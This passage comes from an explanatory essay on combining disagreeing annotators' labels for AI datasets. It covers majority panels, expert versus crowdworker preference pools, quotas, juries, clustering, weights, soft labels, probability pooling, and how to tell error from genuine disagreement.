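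10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 16.3%.

| Annotators per comment | Share of these comments that get the community's label |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 3 | 21.6% |
| 5 | 16.3% |
| 11 | 7.8% |
| 21 | 2.6% |
| 101 | 0.001% |

This is the jury theorem's formula, with the community's share of the pool in place of competence. Every row uses majority rule, so all of them satisfy May's conditions. A project that hires more annotators to make its labels more stable therefore also removes the minority's influence. Only a panel of one gives the community a share of the labels equal to its share of the pool, and chance then determines which comments its members label.

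With small panels, recruitment matters at least as much as panel size. If the community makes up 10% of the pool instead of 30%, panels of five give its label to 0.9% of these comments. If it makes up 45%, they give its label to 41%. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, note that American workers on Mechanical Turk, a large crowdsourcing platform, are disproportionately white and young. They also cite a finding that merged labels agree disproportionately with white annotators.

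Some annotators also label far more texts than others. In a Nigerian Pidgin sentiment dataset that Belay and colleagues used, one of the eleven annotators labelled 46% of the texts and another labelled 4%. An anonymous rule counts each label once, so the first annotator helped decide the labels of about twelve times as many texts as the second. Fleisig and colleagues recommend capping the number of items per person.

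### Two pools, the same answers

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, measured how a dataset changes when a different pool of annotators labels it. The main data came from MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons between the answers of six chatbots. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison. A second test used 292 comparisons from MT-Bench that both the benchmark's authors and recruited experts had judged. Two annotators often disagree, so Jha's main analysis keeps only the comparisons on which each pool agreed internally and needed no tie-break.

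| | MultiPref | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Pools | crowdworkers and experts | authors and recruited experts |
| Comparisons without a split in either pool | 2,885 | 246 |
| The pools' labels differ | 23.6% | 30.5% |
| The pools pick opposite winners | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| Chatbots that change rank | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The labels can differ without a reversal because one pool may call a tie where the other picks a winner.

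Much of the 9.2% could be chance rather than an effect of hiring experts instead of crowdworkers. Suppose 80% of people in each of two identical pools prefer the same answer. If we draw two people from each pool and keep only the cases where both pairs agree internally, the pairs pick opposite winners 11% of the time. The two experts on a MultiPref comparison disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time, so this kind of noise is clearly large. The chatbots' win rates are better evidence that the pools really differ. They changed by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points when Jha switched pools, while chance would typically change them by around one point with about 3,500 comparisons per chatbot.

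Those shifts were just small enough to leave the order of the six chatbots unchanged. Two neighbours swap places if their shifts differ by more than the gap between them, and Jha estimates that this difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The gaps were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, and the closest pair had a 38% chance of swapping.

A longer ranking has smaller gaps. Jha calculates that if chatbots are spread evenly over the same range of win rates, a change of pool would displace at least one of six with probability 28%, at least one of ten with probability 86%, and at least one of twenty almost certainly. Jha supports this by noting that resampling the real comparisons also displaces a chatbot 28% of the time. That match is partly luck, because the same calculation gives about 60% with the real, uneven gaps. The probabilities are therefore rough, but crowding more chatbots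 into the same range must make swaps more likely.

Jha also repeated the analysis on all 10,461 comparisons with several ways of settling a split pool:

| Treatment of a split pool | Pools pick opposite winners | Chatbots that change rank |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer A, then B, then a tie | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer A, then a tie, then B | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |
| Prefer B, then a tie, then A | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
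| Call it a tie | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |

"A" and "B" only mark the positions of the two answers, so a fixed preference between them breaks label neutrality for no reason. Resolving splits by preferring A, then B, then a tie produces about twelve times as many reversals as calling every split a tie. Preferring A, then a tie, then B reorders most of the ranking. Jha attributes the reordering to an imbalance in the data, where B wins 1.78 times as often as A. The 2.5% in the last row and the 9.2% in the main analysis refer to the same comparisons, about 265 of them, divided by different totals.

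Even when the ranking stays put, anyone who uses the individual labels inherits the differences. Jha tested this with three language models acting as judges. All three agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 points. One of them matched the crowd on 53.8% of comparisons and the experts on 46.9%, so a developer could report either number as its "agreement with humans". (Other choices mattered more. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed between 24% and 45% of the judges' verdicts.)

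### Quotas, juries, clusters and weights

Builders can try to protect a minority in several ways, and somebody has to define the groups in each of them:

| Remedy | What it gives up | Who chooses the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved seats on each panel | an equal chance of selection for everyone in the pool | the recruiters |
| A chosen jury | anonymity between groups | whoever allocates the seats |
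| Clusters of annotators who agree | item independence | an algorithm, once researchers set the number of clusters |
| Extra weight for a group | anonymity between groups | whoever sets the weights |

**Reserved seats** can reduce a minority's influence under majority rule. If the 30% community gets two of the five seats on every panel, it loses whenever the other three members unite against it. If they always do, the share of disputed comments on which it wins falls from 16% with a random panel to zero. Reserved seats help when the other members are divided. If each outsider sides with the community 20% of the time, it wins 49% of these votes with two reserved seats, compared with 39% with a random panel. Fleisig and colleagues recommend recruiting by whatever divides people on the task, such as the countries where a model will be used.

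Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the user of a classifier choose a jury after annotation is finished by allocating seats to people with particular characteristics. The system then draws many juries of that composition from the annotators in the dataset, predicts how each juror would label a new comment, averages the predicted labels within each jury, and reports the median of these averages. The jurors never see the comment, so the quality of the result depends on how accurate the predictions are.

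The choice of jury can determine the label. Suppose 80% of the community and 30% of everybody else would call a comment toxic. On a jury of twelve, the expected share of "toxic" votes is 47% if the community has four seats and 51% if it has five. Recruiting annotators for an ordinary dataset involves a similar choice, but nobody has to record it.

Quotas and juries depend on the groups matching the real divisions of opinion. Fleisig and colleagues cite one study in which gender, age, education and sexual orientation were each weak predictors of disagreement about hate speech, and another in which race, social media use and whether people thought toxic content was a problem all mattered. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 papers, warn that predictions for a thinly sampled group may reproduce stereotypes about it. Collecting the necessary personal details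 also means annotators give up some privacy.

**Clustering** does not require personal details about annotators. Belay and colleagues measure how often each pair of annotators agrees, beyond chance, on the texts they share, and an algorithm groups the people who agree most. They then take a majority within each cluster and train a model on the clusters' labels. The eleven Nigerian Pidgin annotators were grouped into clusters of three, three and five people. One cluster supplied 9,736 labels and another 1,266, but each cluster has one vote at the end. The method is anonymous because it doesn't use annotators' names, but a label's influence depends on how the annotator labelled the other texts.

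Combining one model per cluster of annotators beat a model trained on majority labels on 11 of the 15 datasets with enough annotators to cluster. But the comparison overstates the advantage of clustering, because on two datasets the majority-trained model had apparently learned nothing. It scored 23.5 out of 100 on the Pidgin texts and 26.5 on a Mozambican Portuguese set, about what a model gets by giving every text the most common label. The clusters' final prediction was also a majority vote, and Belay and colleagues scored it against the majority labels, so a method can do well on that test while ignoring every minority view.

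**Weights** keep their effect as the panel grows. If each member of the 30% community counts for 7/3 of a vote, the community and the rest have equal weight in the whole pool. Random panels of five then adopt the community's label on 47% of the disputed comments, and panels of 101 on about 48%. But the outcome depends on which group happens to be overrepresented in the draw. A very large panel would always side with the community if the weight were slightly higher, and never if it were slightly lower. No weight gives a united 30% about 30% of the labels on large panels. Bachmann and colleagues argue that the weights of different groups should be decided democratically, for instance by a deliberative council with expert advisers. That is fairer than leaving them to an engineer, although someone must then choose the council's members and voting rule.

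### Keeping every label

With a soft label, the community's share on every comment averages 30% for a panel of any size. Larger panels bring the share closer to 30% instead of driving it to zero.

Builders can train a model on soft labels directly. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, compared 14 training methods on six datasets and found that two of the simplest usually did best. One trains the model to predict the soft label. The other treats every annotation as a separate example, so the same comment appears several times with different labels. Mathematically, the two differ only in that the second gives more weight to comments with more annotations.

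Scoring such a model requires a measure that doesn't assume one right answer. Kurniawan and colleagues propose *soft accuracy*, which takes the smaller of the predicted and observed shares for each label on a comment and adds them up. If annotators split 60–40 in favor of "toxic", a model that predicts 60–40 scores 1 and a model that assigns 100% to "toxic" scores 0.6. Both score 1 on ordinary accuracy. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, complained that most papers with new methods for learning from disagreement still tested them against single labels. This has begun to change. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes a series of shared competitions that compare predicted with observed distributions.

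In *Perspectives in Play*, Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025) trained two language models on four subjective tasks. Soft labels brought the predictions closer to the annotators' distributions than majority labels did in all eight comparisons. They also raised a score that gives every label equal importance in seven of the eight comparisons, but they had the highest accuracy of the three methods tested in only three. The largest gains again came against a weak baseline. On posts from the social network Gab, one majority-trained model scored 47.8, the score a model gets if it never flags hate speech, and soft labels raised this to 71.0.

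A soft label doesn't record who gave which label. Suppose a community makes up 30% of the annotators. If everyone in it calls a comment toxic and nobody else does, the comment gets 30%. So does a comment that every annotator, regardless of group, has a 30% chance of calling toxic. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* distinguishes a weak form of perspectivism, which may weight annotators unequally but still ends with one label, from a strong form, which models the full distribution and takes annotators' characteristics into account.

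Other models predict what each annotator would say. Xu and Jurgens describe two main designs. One shares most of the network between annotators and gives each person a separate output. The other represents each person by a learned list of numbers, which works better when thousands of people have each labelled only a few items. They find that the most successful methods share information between similar people without treating them as identical. These models produce a profile of predicted votes, so somebody still has to decide whether and how to combine them.

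### Averaging probabilities

Averaging meets a combination of conditions that Arrow's theorem rules out for rankings. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, set out the theory for people who each assign probabilities. *Linear pooling* gives an event X the collective probability

P(X) = w₁P₁(X) + w₂P₂(X) + … + wₙPₙ(X),

where the weights are not negative and add up to one. A soft label is the case in which the weights are equal and each annotator puts probability 1 on a single label.

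If everyone gives "threat" the same probability, the average is that probability, which is unanimity. The pooled figure for "threat" depends only on the annotators' figures for "threat", which is independence. With equal weights, the rule is also anonymous. János Aczél and Carl Wagner in 1980, and Kevin McConway in 1981, proved that unanimity and independence together permit nothing except linear pooling. (This needs at least three labels.)

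The reason is that probabilities have to add up. If every annotator gives "threat" zero probability, then by unanimity its pooled probability is also zero. "Insult" and "insult or threat" must then have the same pooled probability, so the same function must produce both. Repeating this argument shows that one function serves every label. When "threat" does have some probability, the pooled figures for "insult" and "threat" must add up to the figure for "insult or threat". Applying the function to a sum must therefore give the same result as applying it to each part and adding the results, and only a weighted sum does this while staying between 0 and 1. The median doesn't. If three annotators are each certain of a different label, the median probability of every label is zero, so the pooled probabilities don't add up to 1.

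Linear pooling fails in other ways. Albert Madansky showed in 1964 that, unless one person has all the weight, it can conflict with Bayesian updating, the standard way to revise probabilities after learning something new. Suppose two annotators consider whether a comment is toxic and whether its author was joking with a friend:

| | Chance of a joke between friends | Chance that it is toxic if so |
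|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 80% | 10% |
| Annotator 2 | 20% | 60% |

The project then learns that the comment was a joke between friends. If both annotators revise their views before the project pools them, the average chance that the comment is toxic is 35%. If the project pools their views first and then revises the result, the chance is 20%, which comes from dividing the pooled chance of a toxic joke (10%) by the pooled chance of a joke (50%).

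Elkin and Pettigrew don't think this is a serious fault. Howard Raiffa showed in 1968 that the two orders give the same result if the weights change in proportion to how strongly each person expected the news. Here the weights would become 80% and 20%, which gives 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%. It seems right to trust the first annotator more after such a good prediction. That reply works when labels are evidence. If they are people's own judgements, guessing the context correctly is no reason to give anyone a larger vote, and it is better to show everyone the context and ask again.

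Pooling can also make two labels appear related when every annotator considers them unrelated. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) lists this objection alongside the one about updating. Suppose one annotator gives "insult" and "threat" a 90% chance each, another gives them 10% each, and both consider the two labels independent. The pooled chance of each label is 50%, but the pooled chance of both is 41%, rather than the 25% that independence would imply. A system that uses the pooled probabilities will therefore treat an insult as evidence of a threat.

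The main alternative, *geometric pooling*, multiplies the probabilities people give each label, takes a root and rescales the results to add up to one. It fits with Bayesian updating but breaks independence. If two people both give "spam" 50% but split the rest between "insult" and "threat" in opposite ways, the pooled probability of "spam" can be 51.5%. Geometric pooling is also useless for ordinary labels, because a person who answers "toxic" gives "acceptable" probability zero, and a single zero makes a label's pooled probability zero. If the panel disagrees, every label gets zero and there is no result.

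### When one action has to follow

A platform can store a soft label of 60%, but it still has to either remove the comment or leave it up. If it removes everything above 50%, it is using majority rule. A threshold of 80% breaks label neutrality. With three possible actions, the platform also has to choose between rules. The nine annotators who gave four "acceptable", two "borderline" and three "violating" labels produce one soft label, but using the most common answer would leave the comment up, while using the median would treat it as borderline. Arrow's problem likewise returns if a chatbot has to rank its possible answers for people who want different things.

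Postponing the choice is still worthwhile, because each service can set a threshold that suits the consequences of its own mistakes. The people affected can also challenge a published threshold more easily than one hidden in the training labels. But a threshold can't correct an unrepresentative pool of labelers. If recruitment cut the community's share of the pool from 30% to 10%, its share of the soft label fell too.

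Some conflicts don't need a vote. In an example from Fleisig and colleagues, one person prefers a chatbot answer because it isn't discriminatory and another prefers a different answer because it is concise, but a third answer could be both. Giving every user a personal model could avoid more conflicts, but Fleisig and colleagues point out that it would also serve misinformation to people who already believe it, so someone has to decide where personalization stops. Personalization also can't resolve conflicts over how to moderate a shared forum.

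### Disagreement and plain error

*Perspectivism* is the view that builders should preserve annotators' differing opinions instead of reducing them to one label. Its supporters argue that much of what builders discard as noise is information. Plank prefers the term "human label variation" to "disagreement", because two different labels can both be right. Fleisig and colleagues add that an annotator far from the average is biased only in the statistical sense. If that person belongs to the community a comment is about, the average label may be the prejudiced one.

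Recent evidence suggests that carelessness explains only part of the variation. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples. The analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of those disagreements to pure error.

The critics' best evidence is that people also disagree with themselves. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four tasks. That rate alone could create a lot of apparent diversity. Suppose there are two labels and everybody holds the same settled view, but each answer has a 14.6% chance of departing from it at random, which produces 25% inconsistency. Five such people would all agree on only 45% of comments. A perspectivist dataset would record differing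 views on the other 55%, though there were none. Real inconsistency is probably concentrated on hard items, and some of it comes from people who are torn, so this is an upper estimate of the problem.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues found both error and real variation when they asked annotators to re-examine their own explanations and had peers judge them too. Annotators stood by 88.6% of their 1,933 explained labels, and a majority of their peers accepted 82.8%. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after the researchers removed the labels that annotators no longer stood by, and to 0.69 when they kept only those that peers accepted. The second rise is harder to interpret, because peers may reject a minority's reading as well as a mistake.

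Few perspectivists deny that errors exist. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) accepts that with unmerged data it is always unclear which differences are errors, and doesn't try to settle how many are. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) likewise divides the variation into signal and noise, and mentions blurry images as one source of noise. The practical disagreement is about what to do with a split among annotators before anyone knows its cause. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends fixing the guidelines and correcting mistakes in tasks where a label has a true value, and recording the split in tasks where annotators have to draw on their own beliefs.

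That is sensible, but many tasks contain both kinds of split, and the usual ways of finding errors are dangerous for minorities. A rule that drops annotators who often dissent would drop the whole 30% community. If most of the dataset consisted of the disputed comments, Dawid–Skene would do worse, because it would estimate that the community's members are usually wrong and count their "toxic" labels as evidence for "acceptable".

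Fleisig and colleagues suggest instead checking whether each person answers consistently, by giving them some items twice. This check catches somebody who clicks at random without rejecting a member of the community who gives the same answer both times. It can't catch a person who misunderstands the guideline in the same way every time, so a project also needs some items for which it is prepared to call an answer wrong. A picture of a painted bird could fairly be labelled "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". People agree much less about which answers are clearly wrong for hate speech, so a project should publish its rules for rejecting answers and the labels it discarded under them.
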